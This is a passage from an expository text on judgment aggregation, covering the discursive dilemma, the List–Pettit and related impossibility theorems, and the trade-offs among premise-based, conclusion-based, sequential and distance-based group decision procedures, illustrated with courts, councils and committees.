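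The objection is right about opinion polls. If the council had only asked residents for their views, it could publish all the majorities side by side without asserting anything false. Pettit's reply, set out in his joint article with List, is about groups that do more than report their members' opinions. These groups make commitments, act on them later and have to justify them to other people. Whether or not such groups have minds, they can't do any of this well if their judgments contradict each other.

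List and Pettit give the example of a political party that decides by majority vote over several months. In January it promises to cut taxes, and in June it promises to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party expects a surplus that would pay for one of the two promises, rules out borrowing, and consists of three equal factions. The first wants both promises and accepts the cuts. The second wants only the tax cut and the third wants only the defence spending, so neither sees any need for cuts elsewhere. As in the contract case, majorities will support both promises and oppose the cuts needed to pay for them. Although every member has a workable budget in mind, the party's votes don't produce one, so it has to break a promise or overrule its September majority.

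The need to give reasons leads to the same demand. A promotions committee has to decide whether a candidate is qualified and experienced as well as whether to promote her. An association may have to justify its actions by its charter. If such a body accepts all the grounds for a decision and then decides the opposite, it cannot justify its decision to anyone who asks. List distinguishes between being able to give reasons for one's actions and being coherent across issues and over time. People normally apply both standards to individuals, and Pettit's argument extends them to groups.

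Hitt's data suggest that a group's failure to meet these standards also affects people outside the group. Lower courts are supposed to follow the Supreme Court's reasoning, which is hard when a majority of the justices rejected each line of reasoning. Federal district courts followed these precedents about 46 per cent less often than other precedents, after controlling for the subject of the case, its age and several other features. The cases may also have been harder in ways that Hitt could not measure, so the contradiction may not account for the whole difference.

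Some groups can reasonably decline to give reasons. In List's example, which is close to Sunstein's case for agreeing on particulars, legislators who have different reasons for protecting a natural habitat vote to protect it without agreeing on why. But withholding reasons does not help the party with its budget, because it has to act on taxes, defence and other spending, and it can still adopt policies on these that it cannot carry out together.

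It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond organised groups. Pettit applies it to political society as a whole, which Mongin regards as the one doubtful item on his list. An electorate has no spokesman and does not have to explain its votes. If voters approve a tax cut and an expensive new service on the same day, nobody can accuse any individual voter of inconsistency, but officials still have to find the money to carry out both decisions.

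## The limits of deciding each proposition separately

A group whose majority votes keep contradicting each other might try a two-thirds rule or some other way of voting on each proposition separately. List and Pettit proved that no rule of this kind can guarantee a consistent and complete result while treating all members and all propositions alike.

### The first theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns aggregation rules that meet four conditions:

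- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgment set is always consistent and complete.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members exchange judgment sets.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

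Systematicity requires both independence and equal treatment of all propositions. When the number of voters is odd, majority voting meets every condition except the consistency part of collective rationality.

Suppose the agenda contains two unconnected propositions, p and q, together with "p and q" and the negations of all three. According to the theorem, no rule for two or more people meets all four conditions. The same holds if "p or q" or "if p then q" replaces "p and q".

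Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of people who accept a proposition can matter. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither. For any odd number n of at least 3, consider this profile:

| Number of people | p | q | p and q | not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
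| (n − 3)/2 | no | no | no | yes |

The propositions p, q and "not both" each have (n + 1)/2 supporters. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "p and q" to be complete, which contradicts its rejection of p and q individually. If n is even, let half the people accept both p and q and the other half reject at least one of them. Then "p and q" and its negation have equal support, and the group must accept both or neither.

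With three people, the profile is the contract case. With 101 people, 50 accept both p and q, 49 accept neither, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q, so p, q and "not both" each have 51 supporters. Majority voting accepts all three, which together are contradictory. A two-thirds rule avoids the contradiction by accepting none of the three and none of their negations.

List and Pettit admit that systematicity is demanding. Many groups violate it on purpose, for example by requiring two-thirds to amend a constitution and a bare majority to pass a law. Some also violate anonymity by giving the chair a casting vote. Later theorems therefore drop anonymity and the equal treatment of propositions, and keep only independence.

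### When independence leads to dictatorship

Dropping these conditions helps on some agendas but not on others, depending on how the propositions are logically connected. Two definitions make these connections precise.

An inconsistent set of propositions is *minimally inconsistent* if removing any one member makes it consistent, as with {Build, not-River, not-Hill} or the pair {River, Hill}. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on it to any other. At each step, one proposition entails the next, either alone or together with others on the agenda. The first proposition, any added ones and the negation of the conclusion must form a minimally inconsistent set, which means that every added proposition is needed for the inference.

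The road agenda is path-connected, because this chain passes through all six of its propositions and returns to the start:

| From | With the help of | To |
|---|---|---|
| Build | not-Hill | River |
| River | nothing | not-Hill |
| not-Hill | not-River | not-Build |
| not-Build | nothing | not-River |
| not-River | Build | Hill |
| Hill | nothing | Build |

Mongin reports Nehring and Puppe's proof that, on a path-connected agenda, only a dictatorship can satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and two further conditions. The first is that the group accepts any proposition that everybody accepts. The second, *monotonicity*, is that the group still accepts a proposition it already accepted if one more person comes to support it.

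Say that one or more councillors can *carry* a proposition if the group accepts it when they accept it and everyone else rejects it. Suppose there are three councillors, and Ada can carry Build alone. She wants the river road, while Ben and Cora want no road. All three reject the hill route, so the group does too. The group accepts Build because Ada can carry it, so it must also accept River, which only Ada supports. By independence, Ada can then carry River whatever the councillors think about the other propositions. The same reasoning applies to every row of the table and to pairs of councillors, so any councillor or pair that can carry one proposition can carry all six.

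Suppose that no councillor can carry any proposition alone. Whenever only Ada accepts a proposition, the group rejects it and accepts its negation, which only Ben and Cora support. So Ben and Cora can carry propositions together, and the same argument applies to every other pair. But suppose Ada wants the river road, Ben wants the hill road and Cora wants no road. Ada and Ben carry Build, Ben and Cora carry not-River, and Ada and Cora carry not-Hill. The council has then voted for a road and against both routes. To avoid this, some councillor must be able to carry every proposition alone. By monotonicity, the group still accepts a proposition when more councillors support it, so it accepts everything that this councillor accepts.

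Dokow and Holzman, and independently Dietrich and List, showed that monotonicity is unnecessary if the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are negated. The road agenda has such a set, {River, Hill}, which becomes {not-River, not-Hill}. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation: a survey*, give an agenda without one, consisting of p, q, "p if and only if q" and their negations. An odd number of people can judge these propositions without contradiction by accepting each one that has an odd number of supporters. Nobody is a dictator under this rule, but it is hard to imagine a group adopting it, because a proposition with three supporters is rejected if it gains a fourth.

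### Which agendas are safe

The table lists the aggregation rules that remain possible if the group decides each proposition separately, never contradicts itself, leaves nothing undecided, and respects unanimity and monotonicity. The number of voters is assumed to be odd and at least three.

| Agenda | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| One question, or several unconnected ones | majority voting, among others |
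| A general rule and only some of the cases it covers | majority voting, among others |
| Contract, breach and liability, with the law taken as given | rules that give certain members a veto |
| The same, with the law also put to the vote | dictatorship |
| A road and both of its possible routes | dictatorship |
| Which members belong to a certain club, if it cannot be empty or include everyone | dictatorship |

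Majority voting is sure to produce consistent judgments if and only if every minimally inconsistent set in the agenda has two members. This is why "allow every peaceful march" is a safer rule to vote on than "allow all three of these marches". The wider rule can conflict only with refusing a single march. Rejecting the narrower rule also conflicts with permitting all three marches, which creates a minimally inconsistent set of four judgments.

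Under an *oligarchy*, the court in the contract case accepts that there was a contract, that there was a breach, or that the defendant is liable only if every judge in a fixed set agrees. Otherwise, it rejects the proposition. If the set includes all the judges, the rule treats them equally but favours the defendant, because a single judge can block any of the plaintiff's claims. Some courts may want that bias in criminal cases, but it is harder to defend in a contract dispute.

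If the judges also vote on the law, the agenda becomes path-connected and even these veto rules fail. Mongin considers it realistic that judges apply the law without voting on it, so the result that allows veto rules may be the right one for courts. That result does not apply to the town council, because the facts that connect a road to its routes are already enough to leave dictatorship as the only possible rule.

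Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1951, for rules that turn individual rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking. If a rule works for every profile, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two candidates only by how people order those two, it must be a dictatorship. Condorcet had broken rankings down into judgments such as "A is preferable to B". These judgments are connected because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Dietrich and List showed that the agenda of these judgments is path-connected and meets the further condition about negating two members. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties therefore follows from the theorem about judgments, although Mongin notes that the proof is more roundabout when ties are allowed. Groups that replace rankings with yes-or-no questions still face Arrow's problem if the questions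 are connected in this way.

### Claims about all possible situations

The first theorem covered only statements built with "and", "or", "not" and a simple form of "if". *A generalised model of judgment aggregation* (Dietrich 2004) extended the theory to statements about "all" cases and about what must or may be true. The logic must meet a few mild conditions, including that adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. That condition excludes people who treat a principle as a default and drop it when they learn of an exception.

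Nagai and Ono (2026) showed in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* that a group cannot always avoid contradictions by voting only on claims about what holds in all possible situations, and never on particular facts. Modal logic deals with "necessarily" and "possibly". "Necessarily p" is true in a situation if p is true in every situation that can be reached from it. "Necessarily necessarily p" is true if "necessarily p" is true in all of those situations. The agenda in their main theorem contains only claims of this sort, all about a single proposition p, and their negations.

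Nagai and Ono arrange the situations in a circle, so that each added "necessarily" shifts the claim further around it. In a circle of ten, "necessarily p" might mean that p holds in situations 1 to 4, and "necessarily necessarily p" that p holds in situations 4 to 7. If each added "necessarily" shifts the claim by three situations, the claims eventually start from all ten positions.

A more familiar example with the same structure involves ten sluice gates around a lake. Three inspectors vote only on whether all the gates in a given stretch are sound. Inspector 1 finds no fault, Inspector 2 thinks gate 5 is faulty, and Inspector 3 thinks gate 3 is faulty.

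| | Gates 1–4 all sound | Gates 4–7 all sound | Gates 2–5 all sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Inspector 2 | yes | no | no |
| Inspector 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If gates 1 to 7 are all sound, so are gates 2 to 5. The inspectors have produced a discursive dilemma without voting on any single gate, because the stretches overlap. In the same way, two general principles can imply a third whose range they jointly cover.

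The overlaps link each claim to others round the circle. If the size of the steps and the number of situations have no common factor, these links connect all the claims. Nagai and Ono prove that dictatorship follows if each step is also shorter than a third of the circle and a few other conditions hold. Besides independence, they assume that the rule treats accepting a claim and accepting its negation alike. Without this assumption, the inspectors could accept a claim only when all three accept it, and otherwise reject it. That rule never produces a contradiction here, because any claim that follows from unanimously accepted claims is also unanimously accepted. So a group that decides each claim separately has to choose between a dictator and a bias towards one answer, even when every claim on the agenda is general.

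The result applies to specially constructed patterns of situations. How often real principles overlap in this way is an open question.

### The case for independence

Much of the argument depends on independence, which List and Puppe defend as a protection against strategic voting. Suppose a court votes on contract and breach and derives the verdict from the results. Judge 2, who believes there was a contract but no breach, can prevent a finding of liability by denying the contract as well. Under a rule that satisfies independence and monotonicity, nobody can bring the group's answer on a proposition closer to their own by misreporting their views. Dietrich and List proved that, among rules that accept every profile, only those satisfying both conditions have this property.

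Independence also limits an agenda-setter's influence. Mongin points out that adding or removing other propositions cannot change the group's answer to a given proposition. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, adds that some groups decide connected questions at different meetings or through different representatives, so there may be no one who has all of a member's answers when the votes are counted.

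The main objection, made by both Mongin and the legal scholar Bruce Chapman, is that independence ignores people's reasons. A judge's view on liability depends on her views about the contract and the breach, and a rule that ignores this connection discards information. The objection is strongest when everyone's answers to every question are available at once. It is weaker when the questions come up months apart, although the group will then be bound by its earlier answers.

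Restricting independence to the premises does not always prevent dictatorship. Dietrich and Mongin studied rules that decide each premise separately but accept every proposition, including conclusions, that all members accept. If the premises are path-connected and meet a condition like the one about negating two members, one person dictates the group's judgment on every premise. The result does not apply to contract and breach if the law is fixed, because the links between them are too weak.

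List and Pettit also consider handing the decision to one person. A company's directors, for example, might settle matters only when the members' votes contradict each other, and the members could appeal. This is far from a dictatorship as the theory defines it, but it also gives up independence, because whether the directors step in depends on how the votes on several propositions combine.

### Supermajorities and undecided questions

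A group can keep independence and equal treatment if it sets a high enough threshold for accepting any proposition and is willing to leave some questions undecided.

Suppose a rule covers exactly k cases, as "allow all three of these marches" covers three. The largest minimally inconsistent set then contains k + 1 propositions: "yes" to each case and "no" to the rule. Suppose also that the group accepts a proposition only if more than k/(k + 1) of its members do. Fewer than 1/(k + 1) of the members then oppose each accepted proposition. If the group accepted all k + 1 propositions, the members who opposed at least one would make up less than (k + 1) × 1/(k + 1) = 1 of the group. At least one member would therefore accept all of them, which no consistent person does, so the group cannot accept them all.

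| Cases under the rule | Threshold | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 2/3 | 67 |
| 3 | above 3/4 | 76 |
| 9 | above 9/10 | 91 |
| 99 | above 99/100 | 100 |

Support from exactly three quarters of the voters is not enough to keep decisions on three cases consistent. Suppose three of four councillors would each refuse a different march, while the fourth would allow all three marches. Each march then has three votes out of four, but three of the four councillors also reject "allow all three".

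List and Pettit's original threshold depends on the number of questions on the agenda. List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation: a short introduction*, gives a better one that depends only on the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. For a court voting on thirty propositions across ten unrelated contract cases, the original threshold would be above 29/30, but anything above 2/3 is enough, because no minimally inconsistent set contains more than three propositions.

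A threshold of three quarters leaves many questions undecided. The three councillors who each object to one march would need unanimity to reach it. They agree that not all three marches should be allowed, but decide nothing about any particular one. If nobody may march without a permit, no march takes place, although two of the three councillors support each one. List cites the United Nations Security Council as a body that might accept this drawback, and warns that small minorities can then block everything.

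A group may also accept propositions but not what follows from them. Suppose 70 per cent of a court's members accept that there was a contract, 70 per cent accept that it was breached, and 40 per cent accept both. A threshold of just over two thirds then leaves liability undecided, even though the court has accepted both legal conditions for it. The court could add "liable" as a consequence, but it would then overrule 60 per cent of its members. If a group must accept all consequences and keep independence, the known theorems again allow only oligarchies on many agendas, where the group accepts what all the oligarchs accept and leaves the rest open. Supermajorities are therefore useful for a body that can leave questions open, such as one drafting a statement of shared principles, but not for a court that must decide the case before it.

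Using different thresholds for different propositions sometimes allows the group to decide all of them. Dietrich gives the example of a country considering three propositions: that its birth rate is too low for economic stability, that if so it needs more immigration, and that it needs more immigration. Suppose the country accepts each of the first two, the premises, if more than three quarters of voters accept it, rejects it otherwise, and decides on the third, the conclusion, by simple majority. If the country accepts both premises, more than half the voters accept both and therefore also accept the conclusion.

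Whether this works depends on the meaning of "if". In elementary logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. If 70 per cent accept each premise, the country rejects both. Denying that the birth rate is too low then commits it to accepting the conditional, which it has also denied. In everyday speech, people can reject both without contradiction. Dietrich argues that the everyday meaning is usually the right one, and List and Puppe report that the rule is consistent under that meaning. Part of the apparent impossibility in such examples comes from translating ordinary conditionals badly into logic.

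### Favourable patterns of opinion

Majority voting produces consistent judgments if the members' opinions follow certain patterns. List identified one such pattern, *unidimensional alignment*, in which the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it.

Suppose five residents agree that the town should build the road if and only if it would relieve the centre and the town can afford it.

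| Resident | Relieves the centre? | Affordable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The majority agrees with Resident 3 on every question because the larger side must include the person in the middle. The group's judgments are therefore consistent if that person's are. The residents might be lined up from left to right in politics, or from town to country, but the result depends only on the pattern of their answers.

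Alignment fails in this example if somebody accepts both premises, somebody accepts only the first and somebody accepts only the second, as in the contract case. Alignment is even harder to achieve on the agenda of a road and its two routes. Supporters of the river road, supporters of the hill road and opponents of any road would each have to stand at one end of a line that has only two ends. Alignment is therefore possible only if one of the three positions has no supporters.

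The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If 60 per cent of residents want the river road, majority voting gives a consistent result however the others divide. In general, majorities are consistent if every minimally inconsistent set contains at least one proposition without a majority. Some theorists hope that deliberation will produce suitable patterns of judgments, but a group cannot order its members to have them, so it still needs a plan for when they don't arise.

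### Tolerating rare failures

Universal domain requires a rule to work for every profile, including some that may never occur. Perhaps a rule could decide each proposition separately, give no one special power, and contradict itself only very rarely. Nehama investigated this by measuring the share of all possible profiles in which a rule fails.

For two premises and a conclusion that requires both, Nehama proved that a rule close enough to being independent and consistent must also be close to one of the known unattractive rules. Let n be the number of voters, C a constant and ε a small number. If a rule gives inconsistent results in less than a fraction Cε⁴/n² of the profiles, and differs from some independent rule in less than that same fraction, then it either agrees with some oligarchy in more than a fraction 1 − ε of the profiles or accepts one of the premises in less than a fraction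 ε of them.

The limit is very small for large groups. With 100 voters and ε = 0.1, it is C divided by 100 million. Unless C is very large, the theorem does not exclude a rule that fails on one profile in a thousand.

Nehama obtained a stronger result for the agenda p, q and "p if and only if q". If a rule departs from consistency in at most 0.1 per cent of profiles, and from independence in at most 0.1 per cent, it differs from some fully consistent and independent rule in less than 2.7 per cent, whatever the number of voters. For rankings of candidates, he cites a theorem by Keller whose limit also does not depend on the number of voters, so tolerating a small rate of failure gains little on these agendas.

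All these figures are based on the assumptions that every consistent judgment set is equally likely and that voters are independent, which Nehama calls "certainly unrealistic". Actual opinions probably lead to contradictions less often, as Hitt's count of Supreme Court decisions suggested, so a group may do well to vote on each proposition by majority and check the results for contradictions. If it finds one, it will have to stop deciding each proposition separately or leave something undecided.

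## Procedures that decide one level first

A group that cannot safely decide every proposition separately has to use some of its judgments to determine others. It can do this in at least four ways, and the contract case shows how they differ. Judge 1 accepts both premises, that there was a contract and that it was breached. Judge 2 accepts only the first premise, and Judge 3 accepts only the second.

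### The four procedures on one case

The defendant is liable under the premise-based procedure but not under the conclusion-based one. List points out that the premise-based result is sure to be consistent if the premises are logically independent, and complete if they also settle everything else on the agenda. The conclusion-based result is consistent but incomplete, because the court makes no finding about the contract or the breach.

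In List's *sequential priority procedure*, the group considers the propositions in a fixed order. It votes on each one unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, which it then accepts. If the court considers the contract, then the breach, then liability, it gets the premise-based result. If it starts with liability instead, it rejects liability, accepts the contract, and then has to deny the breach, because a contract and a breach would together make the defendant liable.

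| Order of decision | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | yes | yes | yes (implied) |
| Breach, contract, liability | yes | yes | yes (implied) |
| Contract, liability, breach | yes | no (implied) | no |
| Liability, contract, breach | yes | no (implied) | no |
| Breach, liability, contract | no (implied) | yes | no |
| Liability, breach, contract | no (implied) | yes | no |

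For each judge, two of the six orders lead to that judge's judgment set, so whoever sets the order can choose which judge the court will agree with. List regards this dependence on the order as a virtue in some cases and a vice in others. A parliament has good reason to settle what the constitution requires before it votes on an ordinary law, but a chair who prefers one outcome can pick the order that leads to it.

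The *distance-based procedure* does not require an order for deciding the propositions. It compares every consistent and complete judgment set with each judge's set, counts the propositions on which the two differ, and selects the set with the smallest total across all judges.

| Possible judgment of the court | Disagreements with Judge 1 | With Judge 2 | With Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
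| Contract, breach, liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three judgment sets, again the judges' own, tie for first place. The majority's answers (contract, breach, not liable) would have a total of only 3, but they are not a candidate because they contradict the law. The court needs another rule to break the tie, and in this case that rule determines whether the defendant has to pay.

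Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, give an equivalent description that explains the tie. The set with the fewest disagreements is also the one whose propositions have the most votes in total. To remove the contradiction, the court must overturn one of its three majorities, and the total falls least if it overturns the narrowest. Here all three are two to one, so the options tie. Suppose instead that there are seven judges, of whom three accept both premises, two accept only the contract and two accept only the breach. Each premise now has a majority of five to two, but the majority against liability is only four to three, so the court overturns that one and finds the defendant liable. When the narrowest majority is for one of the premises, the defendant wins.

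The distance-based procedure treats all propositions alike, so it suits a council with a list of connected questions and no agreement about which are the premises. As Lang and colleagues note, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures work only after somebody has labelled the propositions. But the distance-based count may give some disagreements too much weight. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about liability only because they disagree about the breach, yet the distance between them in the table is two. Duddy and Piggins, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one judgment set into the other. On that measure, Judge 1 is one change away from each colleague, while Judges 2 and 3 are two changes apart. The totals for the three tied sets become 2, 3 and 3, so the tie disappears and the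 defendant is liable.

Finding the closest consistent set can also take an impractical amount of computation when there are many connected propositions. Grandi's *average-voter rule* reduces the work by considering only the judgment sets that members submitted. It would not break the tie in the three judges' case, because they submitted all the tied sets.

### How often each procedure is right

Whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it are at least partly questions of fact, so one can ask which procedure is more likely to find the truth. Suppose each judge has a 0.7 probability of being right about each premise, whether or not the premise is true. Suppose also that the judges err independently of one another, and that an error about one premise makes an error about the other no more likely. A majority of the three is right about a premise if all of them are right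 or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority is therefore more reliable than any one judge. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of such judges grows, provided each is right more often than not. For an odd number n of judges, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

M = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

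where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n.

If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure gives the right verdict only when both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615. If one premise is true and the other false, the verdict is wrong only when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, so the probability of a right verdict is 1 − 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.831. If both premises are false, the verdict is wrong only when both majorities are wrong, so the probability of a right verdict is 1 − 0.216² = 0.953.

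Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge is right about liability with probability r. If both premises are true, the judge must be right about both, so r = 0.7² = 0.49. The majority is then right about liability with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r).

| Premises that are true | One judge right about liability (r) | Conclusion-based verdict right | Premise-based verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
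| Both | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 49% | 61% |
| One | 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79 | 89% | 83% |
| Neither | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 | 98% | 95% |

A judge votes for liability only if she accepts both premises, so when both are true, a mistake about either one leads her to vote against it. The conclusion-based procedure therefore clears more liable defendants than the premise-based procedure does, and holds fewer innocent ones liable. Which procedure is right more often depends on the cases that come to court. If each premise is true in half of all cases, independently of the other, both procedures give the right verdict about 81 per cent of the time. The premise-based procedure is right more often when each premise is true in more than about 51 per cent of cases.

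### Being right for the right reasons

Suppose there was a contract but no breach. A judge who believes there was a breach but no contract is wrong on both questions but still votes correctly that the defendant is not liable. In *Democracy and Argument* (2004), Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish such verdicts from those that are right for the right reasons, reached without any mistake.

The premise-based procedure gives a right verdict for the right reasons when the majority is right about both premises. With three judges, the probability of this is 61 per cent, whichever premises are true. The conclusion-based procedure does so when a majority of the judges are each right about both premises, which has a probability of 49 per cent. When only one premise is true, the conclusion-based procedure's 89 per cent chance of a right verdict therefore includes about 40 points for verdicts that are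 right partly by luck, compared with 22 points for the premise-based procedure.

Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure is always at least as good by this stricter standard. If most judges are right about both premises, then most are right about the first and most are right about the second. The reverse does not hold, because the two majorities can consist of different judges. If only the verdict matters, the premise-based procedure is still usually better. The conclusion-based procedure can do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the premises are seldom true, because mistakes are then common and often cancel out.

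The stricter standard matters more to a court whose findings will guide later cases than to a defendant who only wants the right verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that deliberative democrats may care more about this standard than about the success rate alone, but they think even these democrats should take the other procedure's advantage seriously.

List questions whether a single success rate is the right measure. Suppose each premise is true in only 20 per cent of cases, and both are true in 4 per cent. With three judges, the premise-based procedure is then right about 90 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure about 93 per cent, but a court that dismissed every claim would be right 96 per cent of the time. List therefore measures separately how reliably a procedure accepts true conclusions and rejects false ones. This is a better test wherever wrongly dismissing a claim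 is a serious error.

The two procedures can differ widely in large groups. With 101 judges who are each right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, the premise-based verdict is almost certain to be right. But if both premises are true, each judge has only a 49 per cent chance of voting for liability, and a majority votes for it only about 42 per cent of the time. With 1,001 judges, the figure falls to about 26 per cent. Adding judges makes the conclusion-based procedure worse at recognising liability if each judge is right about each premise less than about 71 per cent of the time, since 0.71² is roughly one half. Above that level, both procedures become reliable as the group grows.

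### When the conclusion is easier to judge

List also describes cases where the premise-based procedure fails badly. The board of a space agency has to decide whether a shuttle is safe, which it is only if every component works. Suppose one component is faulty, and each expert has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong but finds it hard to tell what. Each has a 25 per cent chance of blaming the engine, a 20 per cent chance of blaming the wiring, and a 15 per cent chance of blaming the seals. If a large board votes on whether the shuttle is safe, it will almost certainly say no, but if it votes on the components one by one, it will almost certainly clear each of them and approve the launch.

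In the contract case, the premises are simple questions and the conclusion combines them. The space agency's board has a coarse question as its conclusion, with finer questions about particular parts as premises. List advises groups to give priority to the propositions on which members are more likely to be right than wrong. A group can sometimes identify these from its record. For example, a hiring committee has a reason to vote on the candidate as a whole if its overall impressions have predicted performance better than its separate scores for each skill.

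The calculations also depend on the judges' errors being independent, but judges who hear the same misleading witness will tend to make the same mistake. Bovens and Rabinowicz report that the jury theorem still holds when opinion leaders have some influence, as long as their influence is not overwhelming. Even so, a real court of 101 judges would fall short of the near-certainty calculated for large groups.

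### Misreporting a premise

So far, the judges have reported what they believe. But Judge 2 could prevent a finding of liability by denying the contract, and Judge 3 could do so by denying the breach. Whether they would depends on what they care about. Dietrich and List, whose results List summarises, call a person's preferences *outcome-oriented* if the person cares most that the group reach the conclusion they think is right, and *reason-oriented* if the person cares most that the group get the premises right.

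An outcome-oriented judge does best to vote yes on every premise if they favour liability and no on every premise if they oppose it. If all three judges follow this strategy, Judge 1 votes yes on both premises and Judges 2 and 3 vote no on both. The court finds that there was no contract and no breach, so the defendant is not liable. Dietrich and List prove that, for decisions with such premises and a conclusion, if everyone is outcome-oriented and votes this way, the premise-based procedure always gives the same conclusion as a sincere vote on the conclusion alone.

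The premise-based procedure then loses its advantage in accuracy. If both premises are true, the probability of a correct verdict drops from 61 to 49 per cent. The court's record is also misleading, because the court has ruled that there was no contract when two of the three judges believe there was one. A conclusion-based court would have left that question open.

Dietrich and List prove that every procedure leaves room for misreporting if the group also votes on the rule connecting the premises to the conclusion, and the procedure must accept every profile, treat members equally, respect unanimous judgments, and always give a consistent and complete result. The distance-based procedure is also open to misreporting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, methods that count disagreements proposition by proposition are generally open to manipulation. Methods that only record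 whether two judgment sets are identical are not, but they ignore how close two different sets are.

Voting only on the conclusion removes the incentive to misreport, since nobody can gain by lying about a single yes-or-no question. A group that wants to decide its reasons has to rely on its members' motives. Reason-oriented members have no incentive to lie about the premises, and List mentions two ways open discussion might discourage other members from lying. A judge who argues for a contract and then votes against it risks being found out, and people who have talked a question through may come to think more about what the group needs. He leaves open how far a group can rely on either effect. Secret ballots on the premises seem a poor choice because they remove the risk of being found out.

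### Private reasons and public reasons

The choice between procedures also reflects a disagreement about what a group owes its members. List contrasts two extreme positions. On the *minimal liberal* view, which favours the conclusion-based procedure, a group should decide only what to do, and its members should keep their reasons private. On the *comprehensive deliberative* view, which favours the premise-based procedure, the group must also decide its reasons together, and its reasons and actions must form a coherent whole. Most political theorists hold positions between these two.

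Liberals can appeal to cases in which any one of several reasons would be enough. In List's natural habitat example, three legislators might each have a different reason for protecting the habitat.

| | Scientific reason? | Religious reason? | Economic reason? | Protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Legislator 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Legislator 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
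| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

If they vote on the reasons, they will reject all three, and the premise-based procedure will leave the habitat unprotected even though they all want to protect it. An official reason could also drive supporters away. An atheist who would vote for the park may object to a law declaring that it honours God's creation. List makes the same point about human rights. Citizens who disagree about where these rights come from can all support them, and it is unclear what the state would gain by taking a side.

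A deliberative democrat can reply that unanimity is weaker evidence here than it looks, since two of the three legislators reject each reason for the policy. If the scientific case is refuted next year, nobody outside the legislature will know whether the law still has any support. This reply shows why legislators should state their reasons, but not why they should vote on them. Each could publish an explanation for citizens to challenge.

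The strongest deliberative argument for premise-based voting concerns people on the losing side. A majority may act out of passion or prejudice, and a vote on the conclusion alone gives the people it harms no reasons to contest. Pettit, as Bovens and Rabinowicz present him, holds that citizens must be able to challenge a democratic decision by questioning the reasons behind it, and a premise-based vote records those reasons. For example, a candidate for a permanent university post may have to be excellent in both teaching and research. If most of the committee think her teaching is excellent and most think her research is excellent, but only a minority think both are, a conclusion-based vote turns her down. She cannot find out which requirement she failed, because a majority thought she met each one.

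Liberals may answer that a public vote on reasons will not always reveal members' real reasons. Outcome-oriented members can vote against the candidate's teaching to keep her out, and she would then be contesting a finding that most of the committee privately reject. Some reasons are also too divisive for any vote to settle. List's example is the existence of God. Many believers and atheists agree that this is a question of fact, but they cannot agree on the answer.

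The liberal case is more convincing for the habitat than for the candidate. Each legislator's reason would be enough on its own, so the legislators can protect the habitat without settling which of them is right. The university refuses anyone who fails either of its two conditions, so it should be able to tell the candidate which one she failed. If it can't, it should at least explain that it decides by counting members' overall verdicts, and accept that this procedure will reject some candidates whom separate majorities consider excellent in each respect.

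List suggests choosing between these views case by case. A group would first decide which reasons to put on its agenda, perhaps using John Rawls's distinction between political reasons, which people with different worldviews could share, and metaphysical ones, which they could not. It would then use the sequential procedure, in an order that suits the decision and takes account of which mistakes would be worse. Suppose three judges are each convinced that a defendant committed a crime, but each has a different crime in mind. In another case, each is convinced that a trial was unfair, but for a different reason: inadmissible evidence, a forced confession, or some other breach of the rules. Both cases have the same pattern of judgments as the habitat example. In the first, List would have the judges vote on the specific crimes first, which spares the defendant prison. In the second, he would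 have them vote on the retrial before its grounds, which gives the defendant a new trial. He uses different orders because in both cases the worse mistake is the one that harms the defendant.

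## How the wording and division of questions change the result

Before a group can choose which questions to decide first, someone has to divide the matter into questions. Two ways of dividing the same matter can lead to different decisions.

### Bonn and Berlin

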